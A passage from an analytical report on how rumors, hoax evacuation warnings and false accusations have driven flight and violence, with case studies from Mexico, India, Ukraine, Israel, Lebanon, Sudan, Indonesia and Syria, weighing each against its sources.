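| The Sentinel Project | Able to judge whether rumors are true | 49.1% feel ill-equipped |

Two-fifths of the people around a refugee settlement said they had heard no rumor in a year, which is hard to believe. Samuel and colleagues suspected that people understood the word "rumor" differently, which would make any comparison between the two surveys unreliable. The question about violence also invites agreement, because it is worded to measure how much rumors have contributed, not whether they have. In Uganda, 43.7% of people highly trusted information from their own ethnic or religious group, and only 3.6% highly trusted information from others. Even a true warning might therefore have little effect if it came from outside the group.

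Relief agencies record why people move, but in broad categories. *DTM Movement Alert* (2023), from the UN migration agency IOM, attributes 4,695 displacements in the Mocímboa da Praia district of Mozambique to fear of attacks, over six days in September and October 2023. Counts of people who fled in anticipation of violence are rare, but "fear of attacks" could mean that they saw smoke over the next village, got a call from a cousin or heard an invented story. IOM's *Memba, Nampula attacks* (2025) puts attacks and fear of attacks into a single category, for 71,983 people displaced in another part of northern Mozambique.

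### People the interviewers never met

An interviewer who talks only to people who left cannot tell whether a rumor made them leave. Suppose a hoax warning reaches 80 of the 100 households on a street. Of those 80, 32 leave, and so do 8 of the 20 that never received it. The interviewer will find that 80% of the displaced families had received the hoax, and some will probably name it as their reason for leaving. Yet 40% of each group left, so the hoax made no difference. To see this, the interviewer would also have to talk to the 60 households that stayed.

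The way researchers find interviewees makes the problem worse. Schon started largely from universities and Syrian schools and used snowball sampling, in which each person introduces the researcher to others. More than half of the refugees in the sample had a university degree. Friends who introduce one another may also have heard the same rumors and travelled together, so ten of them provide less information than ten strangers would.

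Interviewers also never meet people who died on the way out. The engineer who tried a rumored trick at a checkpoint found that it worked and survived, and the story was told in Turkey. If the same rumor led other people to arrest or death, interviews with refugees would tend not to include them.

A better survey would start from specific warnings, because people can remember when a warning came and when they left more accurately than they can remember their motives. In the ICRC's *Lebanon displacement every home we know is gone*, Farah, a woman from southern Lebanon, says an evacuation order woke her at about half past five in the morning and she left without documents or spare clothes. The Beirut Urban Lab documented more than 100 announced strikes on over 160 buildings in Lebanon in the autumn of 2024, according to the Sussex Centre for Migration Research. Researchers could interview every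 household around a sample of those buildings, including households that stayed, and check the times they report against phone-location data. Doing the same for hoax warnings would require a similar list, which nobody appears to have compiled.

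## Case reports: phone messages that sent people running, 2011 to 2026

Since nobody has compiled a list of hoax warnings, the evidence on them comes mostly from news reports of single incidents. Journalists seldom write about a hoax that everybody ignored, so the reports probably make hoaxes look more effective than they are.

### A kidnapping rumor in Veracruz, 2011

At 11:56 a.m. on 25 August 2011, a Twitter user in Veracruz, a Mexican port city caught up in the drug war, posted that an armed group had kidnapped five children from a school. Twelve people reposted the message, including the owner of an account that collected reports of violence and had more than 5,000 followers. *Narcotweets* (Monroy-Hernández, Kiciman and colleagues, 2015) reports that the state governor denied the story on Twitter by noon. Dozens of parents rushed to fetch their children anyway. Some abandoned their cars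 in the middle of the street, drivers had 26 accidents, and traffic jammed across the city.

Nobody had kidnapped any children. The disruption seems to have lasted hours, and parents who believed the story drove toward the supposed danger, so this was not flight in the usual sense. The case does show how little a prompt denial can achieve. Criminal groups had frightened local newspapers into silence and officials often avoided discussing the violence, so residents relied on one another's posts and had little reason to trust the governor. Many parents may never have seen the denial. Only about 1.5% of people in the four cities Monroy-Hernández and colleagues studied had posted about the drug war on Twitter, which suggests most parents heard the story by phone or from each other.

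The post may not have started the panic. Its author wrote that there was already panic near the school, so the rumor may have been spreading before the post. The authorities arrested two people on terrorism charges, released them after protests across the country, and passed a law against using social networks to spread false reports that might cause panic.

### North-eastern Indians leave Bangalore, 2012

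A year later a rumor in India made far more people flee, and much further. Three weeks of fighting between Muslims and members of the Bodo community in Assam, in the north-east, had killed at least 80 people and displaced more than 400,000, according to Dawn. About 240,000 people from the north-east lived in Bangalore, roughly 3,000 km away by rail, and others there could often recognize them by their looks. In mid-August a rumor spread that they would face large-scale violence after Ramadan. The Free Press Journal's *I-DAY GIFT FOR NE* reported a version in which anyone from the north-east who had not left by 20 August would be killed.

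Estimates of how many people left Bangalore differ widely. DW's *Assamese migrants flee cities* reports at least 5,000 on Wednesday 15 August and about 6,000 the next day, while officials cited in Governance Now's *Exodus of northeast people continues* put the two-day total at more than 15,000. The local railway manager counted about 29,000 over three days, according to RailEnquiry's *More than 30,000 northeast people flee south*. India's home ministry gave just over 10,000 for Bangalore, Chennai and Hyderabad together over five days, according to DW's *Sectarian fearmongering* (2012). The railway manager's figure is probably the best because the manager had ticket sales to go on, including 9,718 tickets for two special trains on one night, though it would include some people who had planned to travel anyway. If it is right, about one in eight of the north-easterners in the city left.

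The deadline of 20 August passed without a massacre. Newspapers described people returning over the following weeks, but nobody seems to have counted them.

India's Ministry of Home Affairs (2012) told parliament that false and doctored messages, clips and photographs had created the atmosphere in which people fled. According to a government statement copied in Education Plus India's *North Eastern Exodus 2012* (2012), most of the material came from events unrelated to the trouble in Assam. Dawn describes images of atrocities supposedly committed against Muslims. Such pictures made some Muslims angry with north-easterners, who fled because they expected revenge. This is close to the indirect route, except that most people left before any violence reached them. The rumor of a deadline frightened north-easterners directly.

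Shah (2012), in *Social media, SMS are not why NE students left Bangalore*, rejected the government's explanation, and people did have other reasons to be afraid. Somebody had stabbed a Tibetan in Mysore, a nearby city, and a passer-by had told an airport worker from the north-east to leave Bangalore. In an article on the Centre for Internet & Society's website, a student from Nagaland said that Muslims had threatened him twice in five days. He was tired of the rumors and did not want to miss classes, but his mother insisted that he come home and his roommates had already gone. Shah's objection is fair if it means that messages alone would not have emptied the student hostels. But prejudice and threats were not new that week, so they can't easily explain why so many people left within two or three days. The rumor explains the timing because it named a date.

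On 17 August the government banned bulk text messages for 15 days and stopped ordinary users from texting more than five people at a time, a limit it raised to 20 about a week later. It also blocked 245 web pages. Phone companies resisted the limits because they feared losing revenue, according to Index on Censorship.

About 9,000 people left Bangalore on the day the cap began, which the state's home minister said was fewer than the day before. But by the railway manager's count, some 20,000 of the 29,000 had already gone, and the people most inclined to leave had probably left first, so departures would have fallen at some point without the cap. The state had also deployed riot police, arrested six people and published advertisements promising protection. Meanwhile, the railways ran extra trains, which made leaving easier. The cap did not limit phone calls, and the student's mother did not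 need a text message to order him home. The case is therefore poor evidence on whether capping messages works.

Indian officials blamed groups in Pakistan for the doctored pictures, and Pakistan asked for proof. Early reports suggested that the people arrested in Bangalore had reacted emotionally to disturbing images. If so, they spread the rumor but were also victims of the fabricated media.

### Forged official notices in Kharkiv and Israel

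In early April 2024, as Russian troops gathered 30 km from Kharkiv in north-eastern Ukraine, residents began receiving messages that appeared to come from the government. One had the logo of the State Emergency Service and a map of escape routes, and urged people to leave by 22 April, before the Russians surrounded the city. Volodymyr Tymoshko, the regional police chief, told Reuters he knew at once that it was fake, because he would have been among the first to hear of a real evacuation. He received about ten similar messages that spring. A forged map on Facebook showed false road closures and areas where missiles were supposedly about to land.

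Few people left the city. In late May 2024, two weeks into a Russian offensive to the north, the mayor said that 1.3 million people remained, about as many as before it began. In 2022, when Russian troops came much closer, hundreds of thousands fled, and several officials and experts told Reuters that disinformation had contributed. But a Ukrainian government agency counted twice as much disinformation aimed at the city in 2024 as in March 2022. If false reports had been a main cause of the flight in 2022, twice as many should have had some visible effect in 2024.

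Kharkiv in 2024 is an imperfect comparison. Everyone living there had either stayed through two years of war or chosen to come back, so most people who would flee over an alarming text message had already gone. Officials also had reasons to play down any panic. But Reuters spoke to nearly two dozen residents while several bombs or missiles were hitting the city each day, and most said they felt no desire to leave.

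Residents also had more than two weeks to check the forged notice. They could ask the police or see that the city was not evacuating.

In June 2025, during Israel's war with Iran, tens of thousands of Israelis received a text message that looked like an official alert and had an instruction to stay out of bomb shelters, according to Ynet's *Fake missiles, phantom pilots and spoofed alerts*. The likely harm was that people would stay exposed to missiles, rather than flee. The National Cyber Directorate, a government agency, quickly announced that the alert was fake. Another message, about an ammonia leak in Haifa, could have made people leave, but the city denied the leak. Ynet does not report that anybody left home or avoided a shelter because of these messages.

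Israelis could recognize calls that falsely claimed to be from the Home Front Command, the military body that instructs civilians in wartime, because the command had said that it never phones individuals and gives guidance only through its app and website. People in Lebanon could not rule out calls this way, because the army that was bombing them did phone individuals.

### Genuine warnings in Lebanon

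On 23 September 2024 Israel made 80,000 calls into Lebanon, according to the head of the Lebanese telecommunications company, cited in ABC News' *Israel's airstrike warnings terrify and confuse Lebanese civilians*. The calls were presumably recorded warnings. Schools shut, people hurried home from work, and air strikes killed more than 500 people that day. Within weeks the Lebanese government estimated that the war had displaced 1.2 million people.

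When full-scale war returned on 2 March 2026, the warnings covered a much larger area. By late April the Israeli military had posted 132 alerts online, 26 of them between 10:30 p.m. and 6:30 a.m., according to AP. On 4 March its Arabic-language spokesman told everyone south of the Litani River, an area making up about 8% of Lebanon, to leave immediately (Human Rights Watch, 2026). An order the next day covered all of Beirut's southern suburbs. More than a million people fled at the height of the fighting. The government's relief platform had registered 1,049,328 by 1 April, according to UNHCR's *Lebanon* (2026).

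Many of those displaced stayed away for months. By 30 July about 821,000 had begun to return and more than 360,000 were still displaced, according to UN figures in Asharq Al-Awsat's *More Than 800,000 Displaced Lebanese Returning Home After War, Says UN* (2026). Libnanews' *Déplacés au Liban* (2026) reports that the UN migration agency still counted 304,520 displaced people on 28 October. A ceasefire took effect on 17 April, but the warnings continued. Naharnet's *Israel army issues evacuation order for 29 south Lebanon villages* (2026) describes two in succession on 14 June, covering some places that had never received one before.

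The Israeli military says its warnings keep civilians safe and that Hezbollah puts fighters, tunnels and weapons in civilian areas. Critics object mainly that the warnings are too broad and allow too little time. Under the laws of war, an attacker must give effective advance warning when circumstances permit. Human Rights Watch argues that a broad warning unconnected to any imminent attack is not effective and may only spread fear. Amnesty International's *Lebanon* (2026) says the orders gave no meaningful information about where or when strikes would come. DW reported that in one case in 2024, strikes began four hours after a warning to an entire city, and most of that day's strikes landed outside the zone on the map.

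Some critics go further, including Hussein Badreddine, a Lebanese expert in international law, who told AP that "a legal tool is being used to achieve forced displacement." Israel has said it plans to occupy a strip 10 km wide along the border and to keep residents out until it has removed the threat from Hezbollah. That plan supports Badreddine's reading for the border villages, but it is much weaker evidence about the purpose of a warning that names one building in Beirut an hour before a strike.

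Ignoring a genuine warning could be fatal. At 11:29 p.m. on 4 April the spokesman told residents of Kfar Hatta to leave. Rola Nahleh, who was staying there with relatives, told her husband by phone that hundreds of people were fleeing, many in pajamas, and they agreed it was safer to wait for daylight. At about 3 a.m. two missiles hit the apartment and killed Nahleh, her four-year-old daughter and four other relatives.

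### Hoax calls in Lebanon

Hoaxers in Lebanon were imitating Israeli warnings before the full-scale war of 2024. That July, boys phoned people in the southern village of Tayr Felsay as a prank and told them their houses were about to be bombed. According to L'Orient Today's *Boys pranking people by asking them to evacuate their houses*, the State Security agency said 25 houses had emptied, while the village head said one person had left. The agency was announcing arrests, so it had a reason to give a high figure, and the village head may have preferred a low one. For most other hoaxes in Lebanon, there is no count.

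The best-described hoaxes came around 3 a.m. on 21 November 2024, when people in many parts of southern Lebanon, the Chouf mountains and Beirut received recorded calls telling them to move at least 500 metres away. L'Orient Today's *‘Psychological warfare’* (2024) describes what happened in three places. In Barja, where a strike had killed 20 people two weeks earlier, some residents went out to the village square and the streets and were home by 4 a.m. In Maghdouche, the church bells rang to wake people so they could decide for themselves whether to leave, and those who did were back by 5 a.m. In Serop, on the outskirts of Saida, a shopkeeper known as Oum Moustafa thought the calls were a prank until someone in a passing car fired shots and urged everyone to leave. She went to relatives a few minutes away with her daughters, their children and her mother, who had a fractured leg. By her estimate,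 half the neighborhood left, and some people slept in their cars. She was home by 9:30 a.m. but left her mother at her brother's house.

More calls came the next day, according to L'Orient Today's *New suspicious evacuation calls trigger panic in several regions in Lebanon* (2024). No strikes followed. In Fakeha, in the Bekaa Valley, a call to a soldier led 13 displaced families to leave the nearby school where they were sheltering and wait in their cars several hundred metres away. A man near Hazmieh ran out without socks, then looked up the Israeli warnings and found that they concerned other districts. A woman in central Beirut lay in bed, unable to move, and did not wake her husband because she could not tell whether the call was a prank.

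The calls continued after the truce of November 2024. One emptied an apartment building in Tammine, in the Bekaa, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanon* reports that the authorities traced it to a Lebanese caller. By then the authorities had arrested about 20 people over such threats, though officials attributed some of the wartime calls to organized foreign campaigns, a few with links to Israel. L'Orient Today's *Suspicious Israeli army threat call turns out false in Sour district* reports that residents left a three-story building near Sour in December 2025 after a call that the authorities later found to be false.

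On 4 March 2026, two days into the new war, phone calls across Lebanon led people to leave buildings, including the courthouse in Baabda and the Economy Ministry. L'Orient Today also lists a municipal headquarters, apartment buildings in Beirut and Tripoli, an office of Hezbollah's rescue service, and the Masnaa border crossing with Syria. Staff at the French embassy sheltered in the basement and later went back to work. The justice minister said the same day that the courthouse call was fake, according to LBCI's *Justice Minister* (2026).

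Masnaa is the only place in these reports where both a suspected hoax and a genuine warning caused an evacuation. No strike followed either one. The crossing does not seem to have stayed closed for long after the call on 4 March, but the genuine Israeli warning a month later closed it from 4 to 9 April. This is probably because officials can trace a call or decide that it is not credible, but can only wait or negotiate when an army really has threatened to bomb a border post.

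One call can frighten a whole neighborhood if the people who hear about it raise the alarm. In the spring of 2026 a pharmacist in Haret Saida received a call at night, and somebody fired warning shots to alert residents while the building emptied, according to L'Orient Today's *False evacuation order last night in Haret Saida* (2026). On 14 September 2026 Saida Online reported a similar case in Haret Hreik, in Beirut's southern suburbs, where a resident received a call from somebody claiming to be from the Israeli army and people fired heavily into the air to wake their neighbors. Residents learned hours later that the call was a prank. After more than two years of hoaxes in Lebanon, people still did not feel able to ignore one.

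### Why residents could not tell them apart

People could not identify a hoax by its foreign or unknown number. Lebanon and Israel do not permit phone calls between them, and analysts told AP that the Israeli military often uses randomly generated international numbers for its warnings. The military declined to comment on how it calls Lebanese numbers. The recorded voice in the November 2024 hoaxes also closely echoed the warnings the Israeli spokesman posted every day.

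Checking the spokesman's posts helped only somewhat, because many strikes came without a post. L'Orient Today's *Series of suspicious evacuations calls in southern Lebanon, UNIFIL denies implication* (2025) reports that Israeli fire hit a building in Yater in April 2025, shortly after a threatening call. The next day a call emptied a neighborhood and nearby schools in Jibsheet, and it was unclear whether it had come from the Israeli army. Anyone in Jibsheet who had heard about Yater had good reason to leave. News reports could also be faked. L'Orient Today's *Alarmist calls for caution, evacuation orders for certain regions of Lebanon* (2024) describes a fabricated image of a television broadcast that spread online in September 2024, with a banner telling residents of three neighborhoods north of Beirut to leave.

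That autumn, the cybersecurity expert Roland Abi Najem estimated in L'Orient Today's *Fake vs real Israeli evacuation warnings, how can one know?* that about three-quarters of the messages people were receiving in the Israeli military's name were fake. This was an expert's guess, not a count. If he was right and a strike usually followed a genuine message, the chance of an attack after any given message was a little under 25%. That is close to the 29% in the worked example, where the family does best to leave.

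The hoaxes may also have changed how Israel issued its warnings. Amer Tabsh, a communications consultant, said in This is Beirut's *Fake Evacuation Calls Spark Panic... How to Identify Real Threats?* that the Israeli army had begun to rely more on direct calls because so many fake messages had made people doubt the real ones. If he is right, the change did not solve the problem for long, because the hoaxes of November 2024 were also phone calls.

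### A false victory in Wad Madani, 2023

A false report that persuades people to stay can do more harm than one that makes them flee. Sudan Tribune's *Disinformation and deepfakes emerge as silent killers in Sudan’s digital war* (2026) describes the case of Suha and her three brothers, who lived in Wad Madani, south-east of Khartoum. In December 2023 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, attacked the city. On 18 December online platforms that supported the army celebrated a decisive defeat of the RSF, and the family stayed at home. The next morning they woke to find that the army had withdrawn and the city had fallen.

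They fled on foot toward al-Manaqil, about 60 km to the west, and lost their identity documents on the way. When they arrived, military intelligence officers detained them at a checkpoint and accused them of cooperating with the RSF. In the notation used earlier, T₁ was later than T₀, perhaps by only a day, but the delay meant they travelled after the city fell instead of before. The evidence is one family's account, given two and a half years later. Hundreds of thousands of people left the city and its surroundings that week, so the family must have had reasons to go as well as to stay, and they may have stayed a little longer even without the false report.

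Other Sudanese also left because of alarming reports. Musab al-Sayyid fled southern Khartoum with his diabetic mother after reading on Facebook that attackers were about to destroy the neighborhood. Robbers on the road took their money and her medical supplies, and she died of complications in a village in Al-Jazirah state. The Tribune calls the post unverified but does not establish whether the attack came, so the post may have been true. The newspaper also reports that more than 15,000 people fled parts of Khartoum North and Omdurman in a single night in May 2023 because of coordinated rumors, and that looters then emptied their homes. It does not say who counted them. The war had reached both cities a month earlier, so some of those people would probably have left soon anyway.

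### How far people went, and for how long

| Case | What the message led people to expect | Who moved | How far | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veracruz, August 2011 | Kidnappers at a school | Dozens of parents | Across the city | Hours |
| Bangalore, August 2012 | Mass killing after a fixed date | Perhaps 29,000 | About 3,000 km | Probably weeks |
| Khartoum North and Omdurman, May 2023 | An imminent attack | More than 15,000 | Not recorded | Not recorded |
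| Wad Madani, December 2023 | Safety at home | Four people, too late | About 60 km | Not recorded |
| Kharkiv, April 2024 | Encirclement within weeks | Few, if any | – | – |
| Serop, Barja and Maghdouche, November 2024 | A strike nearby | Half of Serop, some residents elsewhere | The street, or a few minutes away | 1 to 6½ hours |
| Israel, June 2025 | Danger in the shelters | Nobody, as far as is known | – | – |
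| Lebanon, 4 March 2026 | Strikes on particular buildings | The occupants of about nine sites | Mostly nearby | Mostly hours |

Most of the fakes moved people only a short distance, for a few hours. How far people went depended largely on the danger they thought they were in. The callers in Lebanon told people to move 300 or 500 metres, so waiting in a car at the end of the road seemed safe enough. The north-easterners who fled Bangalore thought the whole city was dangerous for them, so they went home. How long people stayed away depended on how quickly the falsehood came out. By morning, people had little reason to believe a threat to bomb a building within ten minutes, but those who had fled Bangalore could not be sure the rumor was false until Ramadan ended.

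Genuine warnings, backed by real strikes, displaced far more people than the hoaxes did. The Norwegian Refugee Council counted more than 300,000 people displaced in the first 100 hours of the war. Hoaxes emptied about nine places in Lebanon on the morning of 4 March. If each had held 300 people, which is only a guess, the hoaxes moved about 2,700 people, or less than 1% of the total, and nearly all of them soon went home.

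Fleeing for even a few hours can do harm, particularly to people who have already fled once. Displaced families were sleeping in the school in Fakeha, in another school near Oum Moustafa's shop, and in an apartment building in Qabr Shmoun that received a threat on 4 March. A hoax that keeps a resident awake for one night may convince a displaced family that their shelter is no safer than the home they left.

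The reported absences may also be short partly because of how journalists work. Reporters usually phoned a mayor or a shopkeeper the next morning, when most people were back, and did not phone again a month later. They would have missed a family that came home at 5 a.m., packed properly and left for good the following week. Oum Moustafa went home after six hours, but nobody reported when her mother returned.

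## Case reports: false accusations that led to killings, riots and expulsion

The people who fled Bangalore and Serop had heard that they were in danger. When a false accusation spreads, the people who believe it usually stay where they are, and others are forced to flee. The smallest cases displace one family. In September 2015 a crowd in Bisara, a village east of Delhi, killed Mohammad Akhlaq, a Muslim, over a rumor that his family had slaughtered a cow. Senior politicians backed the suspects, and the family left the village in fear, according to Human Rights Watch. Laboratory reports later disagreed about whether the meat in the house was beef, so it is not certain that the rumor was false.

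### Kidnapping rumors in India, 2017 and 2018

In 2017 and 2018, crowds across India killed people they took for child kidnappers. NDTV traces the killings to Jharkhand, in the east, where mobs killed seven people near Jamshedpur in May 2017.

Nobody kept an official count of these attacks, so journalists and researchers compiled lists, mostly from English-language news reports. The BBC's *Social media rumours in India* (2018) includes only deaths confirmed in at least two other reports. *Dhule Lynching Takes Death Toll Due To Fake News To 23* (2018), from the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, also draws on calls to district police. Sen's *The Dark Side of Social Media* (2018) covers a single year, and IndiaSpend's *Child-lifting rumours caused 69 mob attacks, 33 deaths in last 18 months* (2018) includes attacks that killed nobody. The longest series comes from the website FactChecker, which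 Scroll.in cites.

| Source | Period | Attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOOM | January to 1 July 2018 | 18 | 23 |
| Sen | The year to July 2018 | Not given | 28 |
| BBC | Two years to July 2018 | 23, fatal ones only | 31 |
| IndiaSpend | January 2017 to 5 July 2018 | 69 | 33 |
| Scroll.in | 2012 to August 2019 | 87 | 44 |

These death counts are probably all too low. IndiaSpend lists five deaths in the state of Maharashtra, but five people died there in a single attack on 1 July 2018. Four days later, NDTV's *Video That Led To Dhule Mob Killing Was Of Dead Syrian Children* (2018) put the state's total at ten. Some of the gap may exist because only some lists include killings over rumors of robbers.

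People adapted the messages to each place. A News18 article on the Centre for Internet & Society's website describes a version claiming that 400 child traffickers had just arrived in the reader's own city, with the city's name changed for each region. It circulated in at least six languages. In Tamil Nadu, in the south, the messages described the traffickers as North Indians who got into houses by posing as repairmen or hawkers. The police never found the original senders. Somebody may have planned the changes, but thousands of people each altering a word or two could have produced the same result. Subjects in Allport and Postman's experiments similarly changed stories to fit what they already assumed.

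The videos that went with the messages were mostly genuine footage with a false caption, which can be made without AI. One, of a man on a motorbike snatching a boy from a street, came from a child-safety film made in Karachi. Somebody had cut the ending, in which the man brings the boy back and holds up a sign about how quickly a child can disappear. The BBC estimates that mobs killed ten people after this clip spread in June 2018. Another video showed rows of dead children, with a Hindi narration about gangs harvesting organs. The children were victims of a nerve gas attack in Syria in 2013. Firstpost reports that police in Maharashtra identified at least five such clips, including one of a boy in a police vehicle that came from a dispute over money.

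The Syrian video was circulating in Dhule district, Maharashtra, when five men from a nomadic community came to the village of Rainpada on 1 July. One of them spoke to a six-year-old girl. Villagers attacked the men, and a crowd of 3,000, according to NDTV, gathered from the surrounding area. All five men were dead before the police arrived. Some residents had asked the crowd to hand them over. NDTV also reported that the videos were spreading in remote areas without a mobile network, so many in the crowd had probably heard about them from other people.

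The *Indian Express* found that police in almost all the places where mobs killed someone had recorded no child abduction in the previous three months. IndiaSpend's comparison of whole states is less clear-cut. Jharkhand had the most deaths from mob attacks but ranked only 19th for child abductions in 2016, while Maharashtra ranked second on both measures. Parents had some reason to fear kidnapping, even if they were wrong about a particular stranger. Recorded kidnappings and abductions of children in India rose by 41% between 2014 and 2016, although many of the victims were girls taken for marriage.

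On 8 June 2018, villagers in Karbi Anglong district, in the north-eastern state of Assam, beat to death Nilotpal Das and Abhijit Nath, two young men from the city of Guwahati. WhatsApp messages about child kidnappers had already frightened the area. According to a police account in Global Voices (2018), one man called the pair kidnappers, argued with them and, after they drove off, angrily told villagers that they had taken a child. Villagers stopped the car a few kilometres on. The lie about the two men spread by voice and telephone, but it would have been much less convincing without the earlier messages. IndiaSpend names WhatsApp as the source of the rumor in only 19 of the 69 attacks it counted, though it attributes 77% of them to social media as a whole.

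In *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, Banaji and Bhat studied why people forwarded such messages by holding focus groups with users in four large states in 2019 and analyzing messages the users had received. Many users trusted a message because they trusted the person who sent it, and some who had doubts stayed silent out of respect for that person. Others thought that passing on a warning about outsiders was a civic duty, or wanted their neighbors to see them as the first with local news. Banaji and Bhat found no consistent pattern in the religion or caste of the attackers or victims in kidnapping rumors, and they attribute the sharing of these rumors to a general mistrust of strangers. They found that prejudice was the main reason users shared accusations against Muslims and low-caste Hindus over cows. The Lowy Institute also reports a difference between the two, with rumors setting off almost all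 the attacks on supposed kidnappers but only about half of the attacks over cows.

These findings concern people who forward messages, as hundreds of millions of Indians do, not people who beat strangers to death. Focus groups also encourage members to give respectable reasons, so a man who forwarded a message for the excitement would probably tell the group that he had been worried about children.

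The killings displaced few people, because most of the victims were beggars, migrant workers or travellers who did not live where they died. But reporters who went to Rainpada afterwards found that many residents had fled for fear of arrest.

### Muzaffarnagar, 2013

False reports preceded a much larger expulsion in Muzaffarnagar and Shamli, two districts of Uttar Pradesh in northern India. On 27 August 2013, a quarrel over a motorcycle collision in the village of Kawal led to three deaths. Sachin and Gaurav, two Hindus from the Jat farming caste, went with others to find a young Muslim named Shahnawaz and stabbed him to death. Local Muslims then caught and killed the two Jats. Eleven days later, Jats held a mass meeting, and afterwards crowds attacked Muslim settlements across the two districts.

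In the days between, people said that Shahnawaz had been harassing Sachin's sister. The dead men's families had mentioned only the motorcycle accident in their complaint to the police, and the sister said on television that she did not know Shahnawaz. A video of a lynching in Sialkot, Pakistan, also circulated with the false claim that the two victims were Sachin and Gaurav. Sangeet Som, a state legislator from the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that has governed India since 2014, was among those who posted it. Police arrested Som, but investigators closed the case in 2021, according to The Wire's *'Weapons Will Be Needed in Future'* (2022). Before the meeting, another false story spread that Muslims had slaughtered hundreds of Jats and thrown them into a canal.

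Vishnu Sahai, a retired judge appointed by the state to investigate, accepted that the video and the canal story were false, and that the video had inflamed the Jats. *Wages of Communal Violence in Muzaffarnagar and Shamli* (2016), an article about a survey of the affected villages by the activist group Aman Biradari, reports these findings and criticizes the rest of Sahai's report for clearing the politicians. Sahai also blamed Muslims for attacking Jats on their way to and from the meeting. The survey team thinks he gave too much weight to a few such attacks.

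*Muzaffarnagar Riots* (Pathak, 2016) reports more than 60 deaths, while the survey team reported nearly 100. *Villagers Affected by Riots in Muzaffarnagar* (India's Ministry of Home Affairs, 2014) reports that about 50,955 people sheltered in 58 camps. The survey team put the number displaced at 75,000, including people who never entered a camp. By December the state government said only around 5,000 were still displaced, while local groups counted more than 27,000 (Human Rights Watch, 2014). A year after the riots, the survey team still found over 10,000 people in unofficial camps.

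Many of the displaced came from villages that nobody had attacked. Some lived in neighboring districts and left because they no longer trusted the Hindu majority around them. Others fled when a neighboring village burned, returned after officials persuaded them to, and told the survey team they would leave for good once they had the money. The state paid 500,000 rupees to each household from an attacked village on condition that the household did not return, and nothing to those who had fled from elsewhere.

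Three men had already died, so the video did not start the conflict, but it could have brought more people to the meeting. Local police intelligence had expected 15,000 to 20,000 people, and Pathak reports that 40,000 to 50,000 came. Petitioners in the Supreme Court of India's *Mohd. Haroon & Ors. vs Union of India & Anr* (2014) said more than 150,000 came. But the Jats had other grievances that week. The police had released 14 Muslims detained over the killings, and the government had transferred the officials who had ordered police to pick up eight of them. Sahai found that the 14 had no part in the deaths, but that their release convinced many Jats that the government favored Muslims.

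People were also already organized. The Caravan's *Calling the Clans* describes a meeting in the village of Kutbi less than a year before the riots, where BJP leaders presented a new leader for the local Jats. Some of the worst violence on 8 September happened in Kutbi. The Centre for Policy Analysis' *Muzaffarnagar 2013* (2013), written days after the riots, calls them violence "by political design". The false reports probably made the crowds larger and angrier, but a meeting and some violence would very likely have happened even if nobody had found the Sialkot video.

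### Wamena, 2023

On 23 February 2023 a crowd in Wamena, a town in the highlands of Indonesian Papua, accused two traders from outside the region of kidnapping a child. Rumors about kidnappers had been spreading across Indonesia since early January, mostly on TikTok and WhatsApp. A month before the Wamena accusation, a mob in Sorong, also in Papua, had burned a woman to death over a similar one. The police tried to intervene in Wamena, and the confrontation became a riot. Twelve people died, including the two traders. Most of the other ten were rioters shot by the security forces.

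Unlike the video in Muzaffarnagar, the false accusation started this riot, as there seems to have been no earlier dispute with these two men. But the town was already prone to unrest. In September 2019, a rumor that a teacher had called a Papuan pupil a monkey, which police said was untrue, led to riots in Wamena that killed more than 30 people. Thousands of migrants from other islands left, and traders in 2023 would have remembered this.

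There seems to be no published figure for how many people fled in 2023. A count would also be hard to interpret, because Papuan families may have been fleeing the police and migrant families the crowd. Only the migrants would fit the simple form of the indirect route.

### The recording near Damascus, 2025

In late April 2025 an audio recording that insulted the Prophet Muhammad spread on Syrian social media. People who shared it attributed it to Marwan Kiwan, a cleric from the Druze religious minority. Kiwan denied it, and the Interior Ministry said its initial inquiries had cleared him. By then, crowds in Homs had attacked Druze students. On the night of 28 April gunmen attacked Jaramana, a largely Druze and Christian suburb of Damascus, and fighting reached the nearby town of Ashrafiyat Sahnaya a day later. Monitors counted about 100 dead within a few days, many of them fighters. No public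 analysis appears to have established whose voice it was, or whether an AI model, an editor or an impersonator produced the recording.

Families left both towns, and Druze students left universities in several cities for Suwayda, a mainly Druze province in the south. As in Wamena, there is no reliable total of how many people left.

The timing suggests that the recording set off the attacks, which began within about two days after it appeared, and protesters cited it. But armed men were ready to attack minorities without a recording. Druze gunmen and government forces had clashed in Jaramana two months earlier. In March, fighters had killed more than 1,000 civilians on the coast, most of them Alawites, after supporters of the fallen government ambushed security forces. In July, fighting in Suwayda that began with the robbery of a Druze trader displaced well over 150,000 people. The recording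 probably determined the timing of the spring attacks and made the Druze the target, but without it some other incident might have set off attacks within months.

The ministry issued its denial before the fighting in Ashrafiyat Sahnaya, but this did not prevent the fighting. The attackers may not have heard the denial, or may not have cared whether it was true.

### Rumor as cause or as pretext

Muzaffarnagar is consistent with the pattern that the political scientist Paul Brass described after decades of studying riots in Uttar Pradesh. His book *The Production of Hindu-Muslim Violence in Contemporary India* argues that towns with frequent riots have "institutionalized riot systems". Known people, whom Brass calls fire tenders, keep hostility alive between riots, and others turn a quarrel into a riot when it suits them politically. *Brass on anti-Muslim violence in India* (2020) summarizes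 the process as preparation, activation and explanation. Rumors are useful in the first two phases. In the last, politicians and newspapers describe the riot as a spontaneous outburst, which protects the organizers. Brass's *Development of an Institutionalised Riot System in Meerut City, 1961 to 1982* traces how such a system grew in Meerut, near Muzaffarnagar, between a riot in 1961 and a deadlier series in 1982.

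Donald Horowitz gives organizers a smaller role in *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001). He compared riots in many countries and found that rumors of aggression by the target group regularly came before attacks on it. The alleged acts were often secret and impossible to check, and the rumors let attackers see themselves as acting in self-defence. Leaders can spread such rumors, but the rumors persuade only people who are ready to believe them.

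The opposing view is that messages can produce a mob where nobody planned one. India's technology ministry took this position in July 2018, when it told WhatsApp that it could not escape responsibility for the killings. WhatsApp later labelled forwarded messages and limited how many groups could receive one. The attacks over kidnapping rumours support this view fairly well, because they were scattered over at least 12 states, and neither the attackers nor the victims belonged to any one group. The criminologist Vijay Raghavan told IndiaSpend that "vested interests" were clearly orchestrating the violence, but nobody has identified them.

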